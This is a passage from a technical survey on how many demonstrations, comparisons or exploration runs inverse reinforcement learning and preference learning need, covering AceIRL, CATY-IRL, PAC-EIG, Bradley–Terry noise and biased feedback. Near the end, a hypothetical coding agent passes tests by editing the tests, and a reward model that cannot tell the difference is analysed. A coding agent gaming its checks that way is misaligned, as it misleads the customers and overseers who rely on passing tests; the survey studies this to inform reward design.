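A lab without a simulator can't place its robot in any state it chooses. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that always starts in the same state and has to travel to any other state it observes. In their illustration, four paths lead to different objects, and an expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert might prefer the treasure at the end of another path but recommend the carrot because the path to the treasure is very hard to get through. The learner can find out how hard that path is only by trying it.

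The AceIRL algorithm turns exploration into an ordinary planning problem. For every state, action and time step, it calculates how far off the inferred reward could be. This uncertainty roughly halves when the number of visits quadruples. The simpler, greedy version of the algorithm treats the uncertainty as a reward and plans the route that would collect the most of it. After each batch of runs, it updates the uncertainty and plans again. It stops when no route could collect more than ε/4.

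The full version improves on this by planning the route that should leave the least uncertainty *after* the next batch and by ignoring uncertainty about clearly suboptimal policies. Finding this route is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

Lindner and colleagues prove that AceIRL needs at most on the order of $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their bound for uniform sampling with a simulator is the same, so having to reach states by acting in the environment doesn't weaken the worst-case guarantee. A second bound, for the full version of AceIRL, can be much lower if the best action is much better than the others.

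This rate isn't directly comparable with the lower bound above. Lindner and colleagues measure errors in the value of a policy instead of in the reward, which accounts for the two extra factors of H. Their comparison of the two sets is also less strict, as Metelli and colleagues point out, because it doesn't take the worst case over all pairs of rewards. This is why their rate lacks the extra factor of S.

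In simulations, not having a simulator did matter. The table shows how many samples each method needed, averaged over 50 runs, to bring the regret below 0.4. The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

| Environment | Uniform sampling with a simulator | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
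| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

In the first two environments, the full version needed almost six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a simulator. In the gridworld, the choice of method hardly mattered. The results for the first two environments also depend on how often AceIRL updates its plan. These figures are for an update every 50 runs. With an update every 200, the full version needed 16,160 samples on the four paths, hardly fewer than random exploration.

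### Why large state spaces defeat the feasible set

All these bounds grow with the number of states S, so they are too large to be useful for a robot with a camera. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is a *linear* model, where d known features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities. The number of samples needed to find a good policy then depends on d instead of S.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* (2024) that a linear model isn't enough to learn the feasible set efficiently, and they give a short version of the proof in *Reward Compatibility* (2025). Suppose a building has a million rooms, and in each room the operator presses a button or doesn't. Pressing is worth θ in every room and not pressing is worth 0, so the lab has only one number to learn.

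If the operator presses the button in every room, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the operator presses it in all rooms but one, θ must be 0, because only an indifferent operator would press it in some rooms and not in others. The lab therefore has to check all million rooms to know which feasible set is right. This is the storeroom problem again, even though the reward class has only one parameter.

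The difficulty is that the features describe the rewards and the environment, but not the operator's choices. If the lab already knows what the operator would do everywhere, the number of exploration runs depends only on d, H, ε and δ. Lazzati and colleagues prove that at least S queries are still needed when the operator is suboptimal, with regret known to lie in a given range.

### Scoring rewards by how well they fit

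In the example with the buttons, one odd room out of a million changes the feasible set completely. Yet if θ is 1 and all rooms are equally common, the operator loses only a millionth of a point on average by not pressing the button there. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes/no test of feasibility with a score, which they call *(non)compatibility*:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^{E}(r).$$

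Here $J^*(r)$ is the best achievable value under the candidate reward r, and $J^E(r)$ is the value of the demonstrator's policy under r. The score is the regret the demonstrator would have if r were the true reward. Feasible rewards score 0, and the lab accepts every reward that scores below a threshold.

The CATY-IRL algorithm has two phases. First it explores the environment, without using the demonstrations, until it can estimate the best achievable value for any reward it might need to score. Then it takes a candidate reward r, adds up that reward along each recorded demonstration, and averages the totals to estimate $J^E(r)$. The score is the difference between the two estimates. If the estimated score is within ε of the true score, accepting rewards with an estimated score of at most ε includes all feasible rewards, and every accepted reward has a true score of at most 2ε.

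In linear models, CATY-IRL needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta \ \text{ demonstrations and }\ \frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\ \text{ exploration runs,}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of states has disappeared, so the method also works when there are infinitely many.

The number of demonstrations can still be large. For a million candidate rewards between −1 and 1, an accuracy of 0.01 per step and 95% confidence, the averaging argument behind the bound requires about 1.5 million demonstrations, because it has to allow for the largest possible variation between runs. If the starting state, the robot's moves and the operator's choices never varied, one demonstration would be enough.

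### What the score gives up

With the score, the set includes rewards that the yes/no test would exclude, and some of them are dangerous. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a person who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and vegetable soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin. Two candidate rewards both give the muffin 0.99, but one gives the cake 1 and the soup −1, while the other gives the cake −1 and the soup 1. Both score 0.01 because the muffin is 0.01 below the best option in each.

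A robot that maximises the first reward serves cake, and the person loses 0.01, while one that maximises the second serves soup, and the person loses 2, the largest loss possible. With a feasible reward, the muffin would at least be among the best options. So a large score is good evidence against a reward, but a small one doesn't guarantee that a robot maximising that reward will behave well. A lab could use CATY-IRL to reject proposed rewards, but it shouldn't give a robot an accepted one without further checks.

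Without linear structure in the environment, the score also does little to reduce the number of exploration runs. Lazzati and colleagues prove that judging arbitrary rewards in such environments takes at least on the order of $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}(S+\log\frac1\delta)$ runs, the same expression as for the feasible set. If the lab wants to test only a few candidates, the S in the brackets drops out. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model is too strong an assumption for many real applications, and they don't test the algorithm in experiments.

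A lab with only recorded data may be unable to compute the score. Suppose the operators always turn left in the hall, and nobody has recorded what happens after a right turn. Under a candidate reward that favours the storeroom, the operators' behaviour is a mistake if the right turn leads there and sensible if it doesn't. More recordings of left turns won't show where the right turn leads. For such cases, Lazzati and colleagues compute the best and worst scores that the data allow.

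### Faster rates for noisy demonstrators

CATY-IRL's bounds contain 1/ε², so an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that their 1/n rate for the reward weights also holds for how well the learned policy imitates an entropy-regularised demonstrator. Their method looks for the reward that minimises the same difference as CATY-IRL's score, except that the best achievable value includes the entropy term.

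Success here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution of trajectories and the learned policy's. The amount by which this divergence exceeds that of the best match in the reward class shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in earlier results. If all constants were 1, reaching an excess of 0.01 would take 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000.

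The entropy term makes this possible. It gives the difference a bowl-shaped minimum, so near the minimum a small change in the weights raises the difference only by about the square of the change. Random variation in the demonstrations shifts the estimated weights by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the excess is about $1/n$. Most of the proof shows that the curvature can't change too abruptly near the minimum.

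The theorem assumes that rewards are linear and that the features and weights are bounded. The learner also needs access to the environment to compute the optimal policy for any weights it considers. The demonstrations don't have to cover every state, the state space can be infinite, and the demonstrator doesn't have to follow the noise model exactly. A lower bound shows that, when moves always succeed and the model is correct, 1/n is the best possible rate for the squared error in the weights, up to logarithmic factors.

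The fast rate is consistent with the slower ones because CATY-IRL has to score every candidate reward accurately, including absurd ones, while this method only has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Choosing where demonstrations start

When the environment is known, choosing where each demonstration starts can reduce the number needed. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies this choice for a noisy demonstrator with a known inverse temperature β. The learner starts with a prior over rewards and updates it after each demonstration, which can be a single action or a whole trajectory. It aims for a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under its posterior. This guarantee may not hold if the prior or β is wrong.

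The selection rule, PAC-EIG (EIG stands for *expected information gain*), compares the robot's current action in every state with each alternative. It sorts the alternatives into three classes: no better, better by less than (1 − γ)ε, and better by at least that much. If no alternative in any state belongs to the last class, the discounted losses add up to at most ε. The classes are uncertain, so the rule picks the starting state where a demonstration is expected to reveal the most about them.

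Seeking information about the total regret can fail, though it may seem simpler. Suppose the robot's current action is worth 0, and of two other actions one is worth 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The regret is 50 either way, so no query can provide information about it, even though a single answer could show the robot how to gain 50. PAC-EIG would make the query because the learner is uncertain which of the two actions is better than the current one.

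Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) proposed an earlier rule that picks starting states where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. The paper tests this rule in a 6 × 6 grid with three types of terrain of unknown reward and an inescapable "jail" in one corner. All five actions in the jail have the same effect, so a noisy demonstrator there picks one at random. This makes actions in the jail at least as hard to predict as those in any other state, so the rule picks the jail every time, and the demonstrations reveal nothing about the terrain's rewards.

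The information gain avoids this trap by subtracting the unpredictability that would remain if the reward were known:

$$\text{gain}=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer}\mid r)\big].$$

In the jail, both terms equal log 5, so the gain is zero. In all 16 runs, PAC-EIG and a variant that targets information about the reward itself both found an optimal policy within 10 queries.

### Trillions of queries in theory, fifty in practice

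The paper also proves that PAC-EIG eventually reaches its target. If the target isn't met yet, some state must have a probability of at least δ/S that the robot's action there is worse than the best one by (1 − γ)ε or more. But the learner always picks the action most likely to be optimal, so there is also a probability of at least 1/A that this action is the best. The demonstrator would behave differently in these two cases, so an answer in that state must provide some information. The proof puts the minimum at

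$$\frac{\delta\,(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon})^2}{4A^2(A-1)^3S}.$$

The initial entropy of all the classes is at most $\ln 3\cdot SA(A-1)$, so the paper's bound on the expected number of queries, the ratio of these two quantities, comes to

$$\frac{4\ln 3\;A^3(A-1)^4S^2}{\delta\,(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon})^2}.$$

The largest experiment used a 10 × 10 grid where every square had a random reward, mostly between −10 and 10. The robot could start in either of two squares, and each query returned one action. With 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 9 × 10¹² queries, but a variant of PAC-EIG met the target within 50 queries.

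The comparison isn't exact, because the theorem covers the unweighted rule and this variant weights each state by how often the robot would visit it. The unweighted rule did worse in this experiment, performing about as well as two competing rules. The gap between the theorem and the experiment is still a factor of about 180 billion, which needs explaining.

Most of it comes from the minimum information per query, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats here (a nat is about 1.44 bits). One answer with five options can convey up to 1.6 nats. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the remaining risk is spread evenly over all 100 states and the better action is better by only 0.01. A demonstrator with β = 4 would then choose the better action only 4% more often than the worse one. With rewards as varied as those in the grid, the values of two actions often differ by 1 or more, and a difference of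 1 makes the demonstrator 55 times as likely to choose the better action as the worse one. One or two answers are then usually enough to identify the better action.

Even if the two leading actions in every state of the grid were only 0.01 apart, deciding between them with 95% confidence would take about 6,800 answers per state, or 680,000 in total, which is far fewer than trillions. So the proof technique is very loose, apart from its pessimistic assumptions.

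The starting uncertainty accounts for the rest. The bound allows for 2,197 nats, treating every comparison in every state as a separate unknown. But 50 answers can convey at most 80 nats, so the learner met its target after resolving less than 4% of the 2,197. Rewards in neighbouring squares affect many comparisons together, and with only two starting squares, the robot never visits a large part of the grid. The paper doesn't claim that the bound is tight, and suggests replacing S with the number of states the robot can reach within about 10 steps. If that were 20 states, the bound would still be about 370 billion. The bound's main value is qualitative, since it rules out getting stuck as in the jail.

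PAC-EIG's advantage over other rules also depends on the environment. In an 8 × 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, it did about as well as *ActiveVaR*, an older rule by Brown and colleagues. Under ActiveVaR, the robot asks for a demonstration in the state where its regret could plausibly be highest, which isn't always where an answer helps most. Suppose a robot makes a choice worth 2 or −2 and then one worth 10 or −10, without knowing which option is which. The possible regret is highest at the first choice, because it includes the regret from the second. With γ = 0.9 and both states equally likely as starting points, an answer at the first choice lowers the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while an answer at the second lowers it to 1. This flaw seems to have mattered little in the experiments.

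To set its query budget, a lab would do better to run the selection rule on simulated demonstrators before it involves a real one. It could draw a few hundred rewards from its prior, count the queries each run needs to meet the target, and budget for the runs that need the most instead of the average. It should repeat this with demonstrators that are less consistent than the learner assumes, because the 50 queries in the experiment came from simulated demonstrators whose β the learner knew exactly. Computing time limits the size of environment the lab can test this way. On the 10 × 10 grid, updating the distribution over rewards took about five minutes per query on a single processor thread, which is as long as a demonstration takes in the running case.

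## Asking for comparisons instead of demonstrations

Some behaviour is easier to judge than to perform. A lab can record or simulate two runs of its robot and ask an operator which is better, instead of asking for a demonstration. Each answer gives very little information, so the lab needs many of them, and the number depends heavily on which pairs it shows.

### One cut per comparison

When a person who makes no errors prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the learner gains one linear inequality on the unknown weights w:

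$$w^\top(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)\ge 0.$$

Here Φ is a trajectory's total discounted features. The weights that satisfy the inequality form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary through zero, and the learner discards any feasible weights outside it. An answer provides a full bit of information only if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

For example, suppose a robot clears tables, and the lab wants to know how much its operators value clearing a cup and clearing a plate. A plate is really worth 1.5 cups. The two weights are the coordinates of an arrow that could point in any direction at first, and each comparison rules out some directions:

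| Comparison | Preferred | What the lab learns | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup or nothing | the cup | cups have positive value | 180° |
| One plate or nothing | the plate | plates have positive value | 90° |
| One plate or one cup | the plate | a plate is worth at least 1 cup | 45° |
| Five plates or twelve cups | the cups | a plate is worth at most 2.4 cups | 22° |

Six more comparisons of this kind narrow the range of possible directions for the arrow to about a third of a degree, which gives the value of a plate to within about 0.01 cups. The arrow's length, which is the scale of the rewards, stays unknown without a known bonus.

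The fourth comparison also needs an environment with at least five plates and twelve cups. In a room with one of each, the lab would have to stop after the third comparison, so the choice of environments matters for comparisons too.

With d parameters, the counting minimum is about d log₂(1/ε) comparisons, or 6,644 in the running case. Amin and colleagues' method comes close, with 6,993 trajectories. Each trajectory contains a single choice, so a comparison could replace it. If judging a pair of recordings takes one minute and a demonstration takes five, using comparisons would take the lab 117 hours of operator time instead of 583.

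Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that O(m log(√m/ε)) comparisons are enough to estimate m non-negative weights that add up to 1 to within a Euclidean distance ε. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the feasible set along one axis, then moves to the next. The √m appears because errors of ε/√m in all m weights combine to a distance of ε. The proof assumes that the learner can construct a pair of options with any difference in features.

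### Chosen pairs and random pairs

If the lab compared random piles of crockery, most comparisons would rule out none of the directions still in doubt. Suppose each comparison cuts the circle at a random angle. After n comparisons, the remaining range averages about 360/n degrees, so narrowing it to a third of a degree takes about 1,000 random comparisons instead of 10 chosen ones.

Random pairs can also be uninformative. Ge and colleagues give the example of a source that offers only pairs in which one option is better on every feature. If the lab already knows that cups and plates both have positive value, it can predict that people will prefer more of both, so it learns nothing about their relative value from error-free answers.

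The lab could still predict every future answer to pairs from the same source. Predicting answers is easier than finding the weights, and Ge and colleagues show that random pairs answered without error are always enough to do it. This takes on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε pairs, or about 100,000 in the running case, ignoring constants.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, compare chosen and random pairs for a person who ranks n objects by their distance from an unknown ideal point. The learner knows the objects' positions in d-dimensional space, and each comparison shows which of two objects is closer to the ideal point. For 100 objects in a plane, only about 12 million rankings are possible, so distinguishing them all takes at least 24 comparisons. Without the positions, it would take at least 525.

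Their algorithm adds the objects one at a time and asks only about pairs whose order it can't infer from earlier answers. Once it has ranked k objects, the chance that it must ask about the next object and any given one of them is on the order of 1/k². There are k such pairs, so the new object requires about 1/k questions on average. Summed over all the objects, the total is proportional to d log n. With random pairs, the learner would need at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible comparisons among 100 objects for an even chance of knowing the ranking.

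These savings are averages, and the problem of hidden exceptions can still arise. Even in a plane, some arrangements of 100 objects can require 99 comparisons, because the region around the ideal point can have 99 sides and the learner has to check each one.

Adapting too often can also reduce accuracy when there are few comparisons. *As you like it* (2018) simulated searches for a point in three dimensions, with a fixed number of comparisons split into one to ten stages. Each stage concentrated its comparisons around the previous stage's estimate. With few comparisons, more stages gave worse results, because the early estimates were poor and later comparisons were concentrated in the wrong place. With enough comparisons, adapting improved accuracy exponentially.

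A lab that only wants good behaviour can choose its pairs differently. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. It trains several reward estimates on the answers so far, then shows the person the pair whose difference in value the estimates disagree about most. This avoids asking about parts of the reward that don't affect the best policy. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method performed well after as few as ten comparisons, even though ten answers convey at most ten bits, which is too little to identify a reward with many parameters.

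### When errors depend on the difference in reward

People often give inconsistent answers when two options are nearly equal. The *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952, makes the probability of preferring A depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

When two options differ in reward by 1, the better one has a 73% chance of being chosen, and when they differ by 5, it has a 99.3% chance. This is the noise model from earlier sections with only two options and an inverse temperature of 1, so assuming the wrong temperature again rescales all the estimated rewards.

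High accuracy takes many more answers under the Bradley–Terry model than with a constant error rate, where the number of answers still grows only with log(1/ε). Bradley–Terry errors are most common in near-ties, which are the comparisons a precise estimate depends on. If two options differ by 0.01, a person picks the better one 50.25% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 108,000 answers for 95% confidence. The total number of answers therefore grows with 1/ε².

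Ge and colleagues deal with this by repeating each question and taking a vote. A near-tie shows that the boundary already passes close to the true weights, so the algorithm stops searching along that axis.

In the running case, suppose the lab compares each state with a reference state and adjusts a bonus until the two are nearly tied. Each answer then provides 0.25 units of information, the most possible. A standard error of 0.01 requires 10,000 units, so the lab needs 40,000 answers per state, or 40 million in total.

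If the parameters are weights on features that can all differ at once, 40,000 answers might be enough in total, because each answer would provide information about every weight. But the two options in each pair would have to differ in 1,000 ways and still be almost tied, and few people could judge such a pair as consistently as the model assumes.

Very unequal pairs have the opposite problem: as with the kitchen worth 5, the answer is almost always the same. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate a difference in reward with a standard error of 0.1:

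| Difference in reward | Better option preferred | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

The last column grows roughly as $e^{\Delta}$ for large differences Δ, so bounds that must allow for the least informative pair contain a factor exponential in the range of the rewards. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, note that this factor is above 22,000 when rewards lie between −5 and 5.

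### Choosing a better opponent

A learner needs far fewer comparisons if it compares good options with each other. Suppose a robot has two new routes worth 10 and 9, and an old one worth 0. Both new routes beat the old one more than 99.98% of the time. The lab would need to compare each new route with the old one about 75,000 times to find out which new route is better. If it compares the new routes with each other, a majority vote of 11 answers gives 95% confidence.

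Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, turn this into an algorithm for training language models from comparisons. In each stage, the model in training generates one response in each pair, and a fixed opponent generates the other. The trained model then becomes the opponent for the next stage.

A weak opponent is good enough at first, because a model that beats it almost every time must be better by at least some constant amount. After about R stages, where R is the range of the rewards, the opponent is close to the best. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most 1 better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability.

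The resulting bound is on the order of

$$\frac{d\,R^7\log N}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons for N candidate rewards, the first for this problem that is polynomial in R. Researchers had suspected that an exponential factor was unavoidable. The new bound isn't always smaller, though. At R = 10, R⁷ is ten million and $e^R$ is only 22,000, and R⁷ doesn't become the smaller of the two until R is about 21. If the older factor is $e^{2R}$, the crossover is near 7. So for moderate ranges, the advice about opponents is more useful than the bound.

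Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent separately, with a preference model answering in place of people. When one response always came from the original model, a further round of training raised the win rate against that model from 86.8% to 89.4%. When both came from the latest model, the win rate rose from 87.0% to 91.2%. This fits the explanation, though the difference is modest.

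### The eluder dimension

The newest bounds measure the difficulty of a reward class by its *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. A query about an option's value is independent of earlier queries if two candidate rewards nearly agree on all the earlier queries but differ by more than ε on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every query is independent of the ones before it, so it limits how often a learner can badly mispredict an answer.

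In the table-clearing example, the dimension is 2 if values are exact, because the lab can work out the value of any pile once it knows the value of a cup and of a plate. For d weights and a tolerance of ε, the dimension is on the order of d log(1/ε). In the storeroom example, the dimension is 10,000, because each building can hold a surprise even after the lab has checked all the others.

Thresholds on a line show how the eluder dimension differs from the measures in earlier sections. Their star number is 2, but their eluder dimension is infinite, because if the queries move steadily downwards and every point so far has been above the threshold, the next one could still be below it. The eluder dimension is therefore the relevant measure for a learner that picks options because they look good and can't pick the most informative query.

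*Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard eluder dimension grows exponentially with the range of the rewards in logistic models, which include Bradley–Terry. The exponent in the paper's lower bound contains the range divided by 4,300, so the bound proves that the growth is exponential but is negligible at realistic ranges. The paper avoids this growth by counting only candidates that are already close to the true reward, so the exponential factor affects only an early phase of learning. These results apply to learners that observe costs directly.

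In September 2026, Ben Yahmed and colleagues obtained a similar result for comparisons. Their version of the eluder dimension accounts for how informative each comparison is. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair of options that maximizes the sum of their estimated rewards and the uncertainty about the difference between those rewards. This uncertainty is zero for two identical options, which discourages uninformative pairs early on. As the learner improves, both options approach the best one, so the difference between their rewards approaches zero, where each answer is most informative.

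For rewards with d linear parameters, the total regret over T comparisons is at most on the order of

$$d\sqrt{T}+\kappa d^3,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the exponential factor. Regret here is the average shortfall of the two options shown. The first term matches the lower bound for comparisons and the rate for learners that observe noisy rewards directly. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards.

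That conclusion holds once T is large enough for the first term to dominate. In the running case, with rewards between −1 and 1, κ is about 10 and d³ is a billion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is about ten billion, and the first doesn't exceed it until T is in the trillions. The conclusion is more relevant to problems with few parameters.

The bound also limits regret but doesn't guarantee that the lab will identify the reward function. If a lab uses GINOP to find the best of 30 routes, it may learn a lot about the top two and very little about the other 28. A lab that wants to know the reward function has to use some comparisons on options it would never choose.

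### When to buy demonstrations and when to buy comparisons

A comparison gives one constraint on the reward function, while a demonstration can give one for every alternative action at every step. A demonstration with 20 steps and five possible actions at each step gives up to 80 constraints, though many may be redundant. Larian and colleagues also include corrections, in which a person improves one of the robot's runs, and emergency stops, which show that halting was better than continuing. Each correction or stop gives one constraint.

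Their full ranking, from a small grid world with two unknown weights, runs from the type that left the least of the feasible set to the type that left the most:

| | Five queries | Unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
| 2 | Comparisons | Corrections |
| 3 | Corrections | Demonstrations |
| 4 | Emergency stops | Emergency stops |

In the long run, comparisons narrow down the reward function further than demonstrations do. Comparisons between a demonstrated run and its alternatives can rule out every reward function that the demonstration would, and only comparisons can directly rank two poor runs. The proof assumes that the demonstrations don't already imply every such ranking, and it allows comparisons between runs with different starting points.

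Comparisons must need more than 20 queries to overtake demonstrations. At every budget from 1 to 20 queries, demonstrations left the smallest region on average over 100 random sets of queries. Comparisons had nearly caught up by 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and emergency stops had levelled off much earlier. Comparisons would probably catch up sooner if a lab chose them, since five well-placed ones leave only 1/32 of the possible directions.

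Comparing random trajectories can even do worse than using emergency stops. In the lava grids, avoiding lava matters most, and people stop the robot when it is about to enter the lava. Two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so comparing them often reveals little about lava's weight in the reward function.

A lab can decide between demonstrations and comparisons by counting how many informative choices each yields per minute. If a demonstration takes five minutes and a comparison takes one, the demonstration yields more per minute when it contains more than five choices that the lab couldn't have predicted. This is likely at the start, when almost everything is unknown. Later, most steps of a demonstration are predictable, but the lab can still choose comparisons that test whatever remains uncertain. A sensible plan is therefore to begin with a few demonstrations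 in varied environments, then switch to comparisons.

Comparisons are also the better choice if operators can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, or if the robot will sometimes have to use its second-best option. The lab needs to generate suitable pairs, which is easy in a simulator and slow on a physical robot.

### Answers that no reward explains

So far we have assumed that some reward function fits the person's preferences, apart from random errors. But a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can produce this cycle, and repeating the questions only confirms that the cycle isn't a random error.

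*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) allows for cycles by replacing the vector of weights with a matrix that describes how each feature compares with every other. For 1,000 features, the matrix can have 499,500 unknown entries, or about 2,000 free parameters in the simplest case in the paper. There may be no best option, so the learner looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, apart from adjustments for a penalty term. This can produce a robot that behaves acceptably, but it does not identify a reward function.

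### When the answers are biased

Answers that are consistent but wrong are a more serious problem. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies the simplest case, with two possible worlds. The worlds have the same rewards except in a fraction α of contexts, where the better option in one world is the worse option in the other. In these contexts, people favour the better option with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. Everywhere else, they choose either option with equal probability. Acting as if in the wrong world reduces reward by γ on average.

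Gaikwad proves that after n randomly drawn contexts, any learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha D(\epsilon)},\qquad D(\epsilon)=4\epsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\epsilon).$$

Suppose 1% of contexts are biased, ε is 0.1, and a wrong choice in a biased context gives a loss of 1, so γ is 0.01. To reduce the loss to 0.001, the learner has to see at least 1,130 contexts.

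Now suppose somebody flags the biased contexts. The lab asks people only about those and takes a majority vote. Gaikwad calculates that this takes at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

contexts for a loss of at most η. In the example that is about 11,500, but only 115 of them are flagged, so people answer 115 questions instead of 11,500. The saving is in answers. The theorems don't show that flags reduce the number of contexts, because the lower bound of 1,130 is smaller than 11,500.

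The argument also has a gap. The proofs assume the learner can observe whether an answer favours the truly better option, but the learner only sees which option the person picked. Suppose a robot can put a bottle of solvent on a tidy shelf beside a heater or in a cupboard. If the heater is never used, the shelf is better, and operators pick it 60% of the time. If the heater comes on in winter, the cupboard is better, but operators pick it only 40% of the time, so they still pick the shelf 60% of the time.

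The answers look exactly the same in both worlds, so they can't help the learner tell the worlds apart. Whatever strategy it uses and however many questions it asks, its loss in one of the worlds is at least γ/2. Gaikwad's lower bound is still true, but it greatly understates the loss because it shrinks as n grows.

The lab needs to know which way a context is biased, so a flag that only marks it as biased doesn't solve this problem. If the lab knows that operators tend to be wrong about solvents, it can reverse the majority vote. Otherwise it needs some answers from a better source. Three judgements from an inspector who is right 95% of the time would be enough, because their majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. In practice, each type of hidden harm would need its own inspection.

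Flags can also be wrong. Gaikwad's formula for imperfect flags accounts for the biased contexts they miss. If they catch only half, the lab has to go through twice as many contexts. False alarms can add much more work. If the flags also mark 5% of the unbiased contexts, only about 9% of flagged contexts are biased, and the random answers from the rest reduce the overall lean from 10 percentage points to 0.9. A simple majority vote then needs about 13,700 answers instead of 115.

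Optimising the learned reward can also make biased contexts more common. Gaikwad shows that their share grows if they tend to score higher than others and the system favours high-scoring contexts. Suppose biased contexts score 1 point higher than the rest, and the system picks contexts with probability proportional to $e^{3\times\text{score}}$. Their share then rises from 1% to 17%, so a bias that had little effect in the training data could have a large one in use.

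Gaikwad suggests training a flagging model on a small audited sample. The sample has to be large enough to include enough biased contexts, and 300 random contexts would include only about three. A lab could do better by auditing the contexts where it has reason to doubt its operators' judgement.

A lab can find biased comparisons by asking the same people again with more information. If operators prefer the shelf in a recording but choose the cupboard after seeing the room's winter temperatures, the lab learns that their first answer was biased and in which direction. Accident reports can reveal the same thing for harms that take months to appear. Disagreement between operators is easier to measure, but this method misses mistakes that they all make.

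All these methods need someone who knows more than the original judges, at least about a sample of contexts. If there are contexts where nobody can tell which run was better, even afterwards, the lab has no data to train a flag on, and it would do better to restrict what the robot may do in those contexts than to collect more comparisons.

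## Setting a budget for open-ended language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by writing text, running code and using other software, often over many steps. A lab that wants to learn what people want from such an agent might start from the running example's figures of 1,000 parameters, an accuracy of 0.01 and 10,000 environments.

| Method or setting | What one query returns | Queries | What the lab must know or control |
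|---|---|---|---|
| Counting minimum | an error-free comparison | at least 6,644 | the reward class |
| Amin and colleagues, chosen tasks | a full policy | 7 (or 6,993 trajectories) | task rewards that the demonstrator takes at face value |
| Amin and Singh | a full policy | 26 (or 7,986 trajectories) | all transition probabilities |
| Hidden exceptions, worst case | a demonstration in one environment | 10,000 | the list of environments |
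| Unselected tasks, centre of gravity | a correction after a mistake | up to 13,000 | the features, and a person who notices every loss above 0.01 |
| Villin and colleagues | a trajectory with errors | 5 million by the rate, more than a trillion by the warm-up | features, transition probabilities and error rate |
| Comparisons with errors in near-ties | a comparison | 40 million | the error rate, and adjustable bonuses |
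| Metelli and colleagues | one next state and one action | at least 4 × 10¹⁴, ignoring constants | a simulator that can start anywhere |

The targets also differ. Villin and colleagues bound regret, for instance, while Metelli and colleagues aim to recover the whole feasible set. But most of the range from 7 to 4 × 10¹⁴ comes from differences in the second and last columns, and language-model agents violate many of the assumptions in the last column.

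### Which assumptions fail

Suppose a lab has a coding agent that fixes bugs in its customers' software. The reward might be a weighted sum of features such as whether the tests pass, how many lines the agent changed and how fast the program runs.

The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that the feature map is known. Suppose customers value a run that passes the tests at 1, but at −2 if the agent passed by editing the tests, and the agent did this in one in ten of the passing runs that the lab shows people. If "the tests pass" is the only relevant feature in the lab's map, the lab finds that passing is worth 0.7 on average, and an agent that edits the tests scores as well as one that doesn't. More queries won't help, because no weights in the reward class can score the two kinds of passing run differently.

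Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, so that only the weights of the final layer are unknown. These features can be computed for any text, but they may not include what people care about. They also have to stay fixed, because if the lab retrains the network, the weights it estimated earlier no longer correspond to the same features.

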